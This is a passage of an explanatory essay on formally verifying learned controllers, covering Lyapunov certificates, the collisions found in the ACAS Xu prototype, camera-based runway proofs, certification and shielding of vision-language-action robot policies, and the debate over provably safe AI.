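$V$ must then decrease whenever it is above 0.00001, so the system provably gets very close to the goal but may not reach it.

### Finding certificates and checking them

Researchers usually don't know a suitable $V$ or $B$ in advance. Older methods from control theory can compute one when all the functions involved are polynomials, but ReLU networks are not polynomials. Researchers now often train the certificate as a second network, alongside the controller. The verifier searches for a state where the conditions fail, the training procedure adds that state to its examples, and the cycle repeats until the verifier finds no more failures. If this process never succeeds, the system may still be safe, because another certificate might work.

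*Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) uses one network as the controller, a second as the Lyapunov function and a third to approximate the physics. This makes an exact check possible, but the proof applies to the approximate physics. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) extends certification to controllers that can't observe the whole state. One balances a pendulum by measuring only its angle, with a motor limited to a third of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. Another uses a lidar sensor to keep a simulated quadrotor 1 metre above the ground. Both need an extra network, called an observer, to estimate the rest of the state, and the proof must also cover the observer's errors.

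The quadrotor also became a competition problem. It moves only in a vertical plane, so six numbers describe its state: two for position, one for tilt, and three for their rates of change. Brix and colleagues describe the 2024 version as combining a small controller with a quadratic Lyapunov function $V$ and the quadrotor's non-linear equations of motion. The 2026 version replaces those equations with a small ReLU network. The complete problem has six inputs and only 275 parameters. Each of its 80 specifications covers a ring-shaped region, $c_1 < V(x) < c_2$.

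Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances, proving 68 and finding violations in 12. No other tool proved any. An ACAS Xu network has almost 50 times as many parameters, yet every tool that entered that benchmark proved dozens of its properties. Verifying a certificate is evidently hard even for tiny networks, because $V$ may fall by only a small margin and the condition has to hold across a large region. The 12 violations mean that the certificate fails somewhere in those rings, but they don't show that the quadrotor crashes from there.

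The cersyve benchmark tests whether tools can verify barrier-like certificates over an entire bounded state space. Its systems have two to six state variables, and its networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Every state a certificate marks as safe must satisfy the safety constraint and lead only to states also marked as safe. In 2026, three tools solved all 12 problems, proving six certificates correct and finding violations in the other six. Each control task has one certificate from before fine-tuning and one from after, so the even split may mean that fine-tuning repaired all six faulty certificates. SuperSimple, which doesn't split cases, found all six violations but proved none of the other six certificates.

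These certificates cover all future time, but only for the model $f$. If the real quadrotor is heavier than the model or flies in wind, $V$ may increase where the proof shows it decreases.

### Collisions in the ACAS Xu prototype

The ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked in 2017 concern single outputs of the ACAS Xu networks. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested whether the whole system keeps two aircraft apart. They made assumptions that favour the system:

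- The other aircraft (the intruder) flies straight at a constant speed.
- The aircraft with the system flies at a constant speed and follows all advice exactly and at once.
- The sensors make no errors.

A collision here means a near mid-air collision, with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and no vertical separation. An encounter starts when the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the range of the networks.

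Following all possible encounters forward would mean covering a huge set of starting states. Bak and Tran worked backward from the collisions instead:

1. They divided all possible collision states into small sets, with positions in steps of 500 feet, speeds in steps of 100 feet per second, and headings in steps of 1.5 degrees. Together with the previous advice and the two kinds of vertical motion, this gave 1,267,200 sets.
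2. For each set, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. At a fixed turn rate the equations of motion are linear and reversible, so this calculation is exact.
3. They rounded the earlier states to a grid, ran the networks on the grid points, and kept only the states where the advice was the advice that led to the collision.
4. They repeated the second and third steps until no states were left, which proves the set safe, or until they reached a state from which an encounter can start.

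Rounding leaves only finitely many network inputs to try, so the method doesn't need to bound a network's outputs. The method is exact for a system that rounds its inputs before running the networks, but the original system doesn't round them. Bak and Tran therefore used the original networks to replay each collision they found. If the aircraft missed each other in the replay, they made the grid finer and searched again.

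The search usually found a collision within a minute, and the replays confirmed that the original networks allow collisions too. In one case, the system advises a turn as soon as a fast intruder comes into range, but the slow aircraft still ends up in a collision. This was probably avoidable, because even at the highest speeds the system allows, the intruder needs about 47 seconds to arrive, and an aircraft flying at only 100 feet per second covers more than 4,600 feet in that time. In a more worrying case, the aircraft is already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turns it back, causing a collision that would not have happened without any advice. In a third case, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction passes from −180 to 180 degrees, which are neighbouring directions but lie at opposite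 ends of the network's input range.

These collisions don't contradict the proofs from 2017, because the aircraft could still collide even if all ten properties held on all 45 networks. For example, one property forbids advising "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. It doesn't specify which way to turn, or ensure that the turn comes early enough or that the next advice won't reverse it.

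Bak and Tran also checked whether simulation would have found the problem. They ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same assumptions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, batches averaged about 17 collisions. With changing vertical separation, about one collision occurred in every 14 batches. Even 150 million same-altitude encounters produced no collision in which the aircraft with the system flew faster than 453 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 882. Simulation can therefore show that the system is unsafe, but it gives a misleading picture of the conditions under which collisions can occur.

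For speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the backward search found no collisions. It checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes, using finer steps of 250 feet for position and 50 feet per second for speed. This proves that the system with rounded inputs is safe at those speeds, but only at the moments when it gives advice. Bak and Tran check for collisions once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran note that standard methods can extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the sets.

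Even this limited guarantee doesn't apply to the original networks, since they may give different advice between grid points. It would apply if engineers built the rounding into the aircraft's software. The system would then behave like a large lookup table again, but the aircraft wouldn't have to store the table.

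## Which properties of learned robot controllers cannot yet be verified

The closed-loop proofs described so far require a written requirement, a trustworthy model of the physics, a small network and fixed weights. Most robots that people want to build lack at least one of these, and which one is missing determines what kind of progress would help.

### No specification

Suppose a kitchen robot must not hurt anyone. An engineer can replace this requirement with a rule such as "within one metre of a person, the arm moves at no more than 0.25 metres per second". This excludes hard blows, but a robot that obeys it can still hand someone a knife blade-first, or leave a pan handle sticking over the edge of the stove. The engineer can add more rules, but many of them need words like "knife", which is as hard to define over sensor readings as "pedestrian".

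*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) gives an example that its method can't handle: a robot should not put a glass cup near the edge of a table. Distance from the edge is easy to specify, but the verified module works with signals such as the robot's position and distances from a laser scanner (lidar), which don't distinguish a glass from a book.

"Do what the instruction meant" is at least as hard. Simulators usually test success with a goal predicate, a true-or-false check on the final state, such as whether the bowl is on the cabinet. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out in *No Free Checker*, a survey of methods for judging robot behaviour, that a run can satisfy the predicate and still fail the task. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added everyday objects as obstacles to simulated tasks and ran a leading robot policy, π0.5. It completed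 57.8% of the tasks, but only 17.1% of all runs were free of collisions, so in at least 40.7% of runs the robot hit something and the task still counted as done.

AI models can now translate an instruction into a formal constraint. Wan and colleagues describe Code-as-Monitor, in which a model writes the program that monitors the robot. The system tests whether this program runs, but not whether the constraint it checks matches what the task requires.

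### No adequate model of the world

A proof about braking can depend heavily on a single physical constant. A wheeled robot moving at speed $v$ needs a distance of

$$\frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

to stop, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient between wheels and floor and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At 2 metres per second, that is about 0.25 metres on dry concrete ($\mu = 0.8$) and 2 metres on a film of oil ($\mu = 0.1$). A verifier can cover a whole range of values for $\mu$, but somebody has to choose the range. If it includes oil, the robot has to crawl everywhere. If it doesn't, the proof fails to cover the one aisle where a bottle has leaked.

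Each point where a gripper touches an object can stick, slide or separate, and the equations of motion differ in each case. Four contact points allow $3^4 = 81$ combinations at every instant, and a small error in the object's shape can change which one occurs.

Engineers can avoid predicting how people will move by bounding where they could go. Wan and colleagues describe a tool, SaRA, that computes all the positions a person can reach within the robot's planning horizon. Someone who can move at most 2 metres per second could be anywhere in a circle of radius 2 metres after one second. The bound is sound as long as nobody moves faster, but in a corridor the circle fills the whole width, and the robot has to wait. Assuming instead that people keep walking in the same direction would let the robot pass, but the proof would fail if someone turned round.

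Simulators hide some of these problems. Without a safety layer, one of Corsi and colleagues' navigation policies broke a safety rule in 1.3% of simulated runs. A similar policy collided in 5 of 18 runs on a physical robot, in a somewhat different version of the task.

Camera images are the hardest to model, because no formula gives the pixels for a given position of the robot.

### The taxiing aircraft

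Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, found a way to verify a camera-based controller by replacing the camera. (The first author is Sydney Katz. Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex.) Their controller steers a small aircraft along a runway. From each image of a wing-mounted camera, a network estimates the distance $p$ from the centreline and the heading error $\theta$. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle:

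$$\phi = -0.74\,p - 0.44\,\theta.$$

An aircraft that is 5 metres off the centreline and parallel to it steers 3.7 degrees back towards the centre. At the taxiing speed of 5 metres per second, the state after a short time $\Delta t$ is

$$p' = p + 5\,\Delta t \sin\theta, \qquad \theta' = \theta + \Delta t \tan\phi.$$

Nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values are pictures of a runway, even though the physics and the requirement that $p$ stay within 10 metres of the centreline are both simple.

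Katz and colleagues therefore trained a generative network on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. It takes $p$, $\theta$ and two extra numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and produces an image. The extra numbers represent differences between images that $p$ and $\theta$ don't determine, mainly how far along the runway the aircraft is, which affects whether a dash of the centreline is visible. Connecting the generator to the control network gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128.

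Even this needed some simplification. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) shrinks the original 200 by 360 pixel colour images to 8 by 16 pixels in greyscale, and replaces the first generator with a smaller ReLU network that imitates it.

The proof that the aircraft stays on the runway has four steps:

1. They divided the range of positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
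2. For each cell, a verifier bounded the steering angles that the combined network can produce, for every state in the cell and every allowed $z_1$ and $z_2$.
3. The equations of motion turned these bounds into a box of possible next states, and the team recorded every cell that overlaps the box.
4. They marked all cells beyond the runway's edge, then all cells that can lead to a marked cell, and so on until nothing changed.

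An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell never leaves the runway. The unmarked cells include every starting position on the runway, as long as the heading error is reasonably small. The result for marked cells is inconclusive because the boxes contain every state the aircraft can reach but may also contain states it can't.

A second calculation tracked the set of possible states forward in time, starting from any position on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees. Within 16 seconds the set shrinks to a small region near the centreline and then stops changing, so the guarantee has no time limit.

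The proof holds only for images that the generator can produce. The generator was trained on images from a 200-metre stretch of one runway, and the proof doesn't cover rain, dusk or a vehicle parked on the runway. Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work.

The team also had to decide which generated images to count. At first, $z_1$ and $z_2$ ranged from −1 to 1. The team found from the first verification results that images near these limits often contained visual artefacts, so it cut the range to between −0.8 and 0.8, which removes 36% of the combinations. This was sensible, since images with artefacts aren't realistic views of a runway, but it means that the team adjusted the set of "all images" after seeing some results.

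Katz and colleagues measured how well the generator covers the camera's images by searching for the closest generated image to each training image. Even the worst match differed only by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. However, the proof covers only the generated images, and similar images may include adversarial examples. Proving robustness around every generated image as well would help to close this gap, and they mention this combination as future work.

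### Camera-based proofs since then

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, studied a simulated car that brakes for a stationary obstacle, using a camera image of 32 by 32 pixels 20 times a second. The state consists of distance and speed, divided into 10,000 cells:

| Substitute for the camera | Verifier | Proved safe | Unsafe run found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
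|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale generator | Earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale generator | New method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model | New method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

All but three of the undecided colour cells had yet to be analysed. Some of the unsafe cells probably contain starting states from which no controller could stop in time.

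The greyscale problem is now completely settled, but only for a generator that imitates the camera poorly. Its images score 0.449 for similarity to the simulator's frames, on a scale where 1 means identical. The colour world model scores 0.823, and its extra inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting, so an engineer can tell which conditions the proof covers. But Akinwande and colleagues trained it on simulated images, and they acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects it to the camera it replaces.

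The colour result also required a less accurate network to estimate distance. The original network, which has attention layers, has an average error of 0.17 metres, compared with 0.38 metres for the convolutional network that replaced it. In about 10 GPU-hours, the new method verified only 10 cells with the original network and 120 with the convolutional one.

### Policies with billions of parameters

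A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a single neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. One such model, OpenVLA, has 7 billion parameters, over 500,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Many verification tools handle only shallow or moderately deep networks with piecewise linear activations, according to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026). The recent proofs about systems with VLA models do not analyse the VLA network itself.

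*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) protects a VLA model against an attacker who puts a printed patch in the camera's view. It uses overlapping square masks, placed so that at least one of them fully covers any patch up to a certain size. The method hides part of the image with one mask and records the model's action. It then adds each mask in turn as a second one and compares the new actions with the recorded action. If they all agree with it within a tolerance, the robot carries out the recorded action. One of the second masks must have hidden the whole patch, so this action is close to the one the model would have chosen for a masked image without the patch.

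This argument works for any patch design and any network because it only requires running the network many times. With 64 masks, one decision can take over 4,000 network runs, though the method stops early when it can. Under simulated patch attacks, the controller succeeded with every decision certified in an average of 62% to 94% of trials, depending on the model. On a real robot arm, it did so in 3 of 10 trials.

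Lu and colleagues state that they certify consistent actions, not success. The model's action without the patch may be wrong too. To conclude that the robot completes its task, they must assume that every run with sufficiently consistent actions succeeds, which is a large part of what an engineer would want to prove.

Corsi and colleagues verify only a small part of the system. In one version, a VLA model called SmolVLA passes 16 numbers between −1 and 1 to a safety module with two layers of 32 nodes. The module also receives 11 lidar distances and determines whether the robot turns or drives forward. The verification covers every possible value of the 16 numbers, so its results hold whatever the VLA model computes. The verifier certified 91.2% of the module's possible inputs, and a runtime check handles the rest.

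Corsi and colleagues' certificate is statistical and gives 99.99% confidence that violations make up at most 0.5% of the certified region. A robot that spends much of its time in that 0.5% could break the rules far more often. Each rule also concerns a single decision, and the survey *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) notes that such step-by-step checks leave out what happens afterwards. In simulation, the runtime check reduced violations from 2.7% to zero. It changed only 1.13% of the actions, but the success rate fell from 80.1% to 68.2%. Corsi and colleagues describe the performance losses in their experiments as small, but that is hard to accept for this version.

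*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) also passes bounds through only a small interface inside a camera-based policy, because bounds on the whole network are too loose to be informative. This gives a probabilistic limit on how far the robot's actions can deviate.

*Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) proves that, for every VLA model, the sum of capability and robustness to attack, both measured as information, can't exceed a limit set by the task and the attacker. Current models are about 1,000 nats (units of information) below this limit, so we can't yet learn much about any particular robot from the theorem.

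### Long tasks and eventual success

A hospital robot should eventually deliver the medicine. No finite run can refute this requirement, because a robot that hasn't arrived after an hour may still be on its way. A Lyapunov function can prove that a drone eventually settles at a point, but the delivery also depends on people. A proof that the robot delivers the medicine has to assume that people eventually move, because a crowd could otherwise block the doorway forever.

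A deadline avoids the problem with infinite time, but ten minutes is already very long for a verifier. At 20 decisions a second, a ten-minute delivery takes 12,000 control steps. No benchmark in the 2026 competition that Sasaki and colleagues report went beyond 40 seconds or 500 control steps.

Statistical bounds can also weaken as a task gets longer. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) bounds the risk of a policy that hands over to an expert whenever its estimated error is large. The proof compares the policy with the expert from the same starting state and bounds the chance that their paths separate at each decision the policy makes alone. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, a 30-second task with 600 decisions has at most 6% extra risk. For a ten-minute task at the same rate, the bound is 120%, which guarantees nothing because a probability cannot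 exceed 100%.

Safety proofs don't help with eventual success, since a robot that never moves satisfies most safety requirements.

### Controllers that keep learning

A proof about a network applies to its current weights. In the lane example from the previous section, the controller steers by half the car's distance $x$ from the centre. If the controller instead steers by $a$ times the distance, then

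$$x' = (1 - a)\,x.$$

Suppose the car keeps learning while it drives, and successive updates raise $a$ from 0.5 to 2.1 because stronger corrections seemed to help. Now $x' = -1.1x$, so the car overshoots the centre at each step and ends up 10% farther from it than before. Starting 1 metre away, it passes the 5-metre limit after 17 steps. The earlier proof is still correct for the original controller, but it does not apply to the updated one.

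An engineer could verify a range of weights in advance. In this example, the car never moves further from the centre as long as $a$ stays between 0 and 2, so the learning procedure could reject any update that takes $a$ outside that range. In a real network, thousands of weights may change together, and the verifier would have to treat each one as an extra input that multiplies other variables, which makes the bounds much looser.

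Another option is to repeat the proof after every update, but Corsi and colleagues' verifier took about 45 minutes on the small module behind SmolVLA. That is too slow for a robot that updates its weights every minute.

Putting the learning policy behind a fixed safety layer is more practical. Wan and colleagues describe a system by Thumm and Althoff in which a robot arm learns to handle objects next to a person, in simulation with recorded human movements. The layer permits an action only if the arm can still stop completely before the person can come within its range, and otherwise stops the arm. The safety argument depends on the layer and the arm's brakes, so it holds whatever the policy learns. The layer also improved the learned policy, because collisions no longer cut training runs short. But the layer can't guarantee that the robot won't get worse at its task.

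### Backup controllers, shields, monitors and trials

The same idea works for a policy that has finished learning. Engineers first verify a simple backup controller, such as one that brakes in a straight line. The robot may follow the learned policy only while the backup could still bring it to a safe stop. Suppose a robot moves at 2 metres per second, can brake at 2 metres per second squared, and makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. It needs 1 metre to stop and covers 0.2 metres between decisions, so it may keep its speed for one more step only if the next 1.2 metres are free. After that step it still has the 1 metre it needs to stop, and the same check applies to the next decision.

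Reachability-based trajectory design, another method in Wan and colleagues' survey, checks whole plans in this way. Every plan ends with the robot braking to a stop. If no new plan passes the check, the robot completes its last verified plan. The guarantee requires that the sensors detect the obstacles, that the brakes perform as modelled, and that stopping is safe, which it may not be on a motorway. The method doesn't guarantee that the robot finishes its task.

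A shield, or safety filter, changes unsafe actions instead of switching to another controller. Hu and colleagues' filter, AEGIS, replaces a VLA model's action $u_{\text{VLA}}$ with the closest action $u$ that satisfies a barrier condition:

$$\min_u \|u - u_{\text{VLA}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h \ge -10\,h.$$

Here $h$ is the distance between two ellipsoids, one around the robot's hand and one around the obstacle, and $\dot h$ is its rate of change. The distance may shrink at up to 1 metre per second when it is 10 centimetres, but at only 0.1 metres per second when it is 1 centimetre, so the distance never reaches zero.

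Hu and colleagues prove that the robot's hand can't hit the obstacle if the ellipsoids enclose both. In their simulations, the share of collision-free runs rose from 17.1% to 68.9% when the robot could move and rotate its hand freely. Collisions still occurred because the ellipsoids often failed to meet this condition. A vision-language model selects only one obstacle as the most critical, and its choice is sometimes wrong. The software then discards the farthest 20% of the measured points as outliers, which can make the ellipsoid too small. The method also doesn't protect the rest of the arm.

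Filters can make the policy they protect less reliable. Hu and colleagues found that avoiding an obstacle sometimes raised the hand higher than it had been in nearly all the training examples, and the policy then behaved erratically. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) tries to prevent this with more varied demonstrations.

A monitor only gives a warning or triggers a handover. Some monitors use conformal prediction to warn that a robot is about to break a rule. Wan and colleagues note that training a policy against such a monitor undermines its guarantee, because the situations the policy encounters no longer match those used for calibration. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes designs that pair a fast filter with a slower loop, which runs about once a second and uses language models to translate the user's intent into formal logic. The slower loop can take account of meaning,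 but it depends on an unverified translation.

Finally, engineers can run trials and calculate a confidence interval for the policy's success rate. *HAF-VLA* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, reports a 95% confidence interval from 11% to 60% for a policy that succeeded in three of ten trials. More trials narrow the interval slowly. In *Where Success Breaks* (2026), typical intervals are still about 30 percentage points wide after 30 trials and 20 points wide after 90.

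Testing for rare failures takes many more trials. If $n$ independent trials produce no failure, the failure rate is below roughly $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Corsi and colleagues' physical robot had no collisions in 18 runs with its shield, which is compatible with a collision rate of up to about 15%. Showing that failures occur less than once in 100,000 runs would take 300,000 runs without a failure, or about seven months of continuous one-minute trials. The bound would still apply only to the conditions tested.

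### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers believe that proofs can eventually cover much more than this. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that people should build powerful AI only in forms that provably meet human requirements. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) sets out a framework with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on it are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate. The certificate may be a bound on the probability of harm instead of an absolute proof.

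In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a way to avoid the difficulty of verifying large neural networks. An automated tool analyzed a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote a Python program that does the same. The researchers then proved, in the verification language Dafny, that the program adds any numbers correctly. Tegmark calls this a toy example but thinks the approach can extend to many other algorithms. He also proposes banning artificial general intelligence that has no quantitative safety bounds, much as the law bans the sale of drugs without them.

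If this worked for a robot's policy, nobody would have to verify the network itself. But addition has an exact definition and doesn't involve the physical world, so the example avoids the problems of specification and modelling.

Sceptics focus on the difficulty of modelling the physical world. We have no complete set of rules for physics, chemistry or biology that a prover could use, and even with perfect rules it would need accurate measurements of the starting state. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* examines several kinds of proposal, one of which would need what the speaker compares to a thousand years of progress in microbiology, as well as quantum chemistry far beyond the state of the art. The speaker welcomes formally verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for other work on AI safety.

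Supporters reply that the limited use of formal methods so far doesn't predict their future use well. They argue that AI will make attackers more capable, which raises the value of proofs, and will also make proofs easier to produce. The claim that proofs will become easier has held up well for software, as the four-week verification of Signal's protocol shows. An engineer can also prove useful properties with an inexact model if it includes generous margins. For example, the proof about a braking robot needs only a lower limit on friction.

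The work on robots supports the sceptics more. The greyscale braking problem took over 1,000 GPU-hours to verify, although it has only two state variables. Faster computers and better verifiers will reduce that time, but they won't show that the generated images match what a real camera records. People can only test that match by collecting images, so the guarantee for the real car can be no stronger than this evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that their certificates hold relative to the world model. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether anyone can build a good enough model for a robot that works among people, over a whole task. A backup controller can rely on a much more limited model, which only has to be right about the next few seconds.
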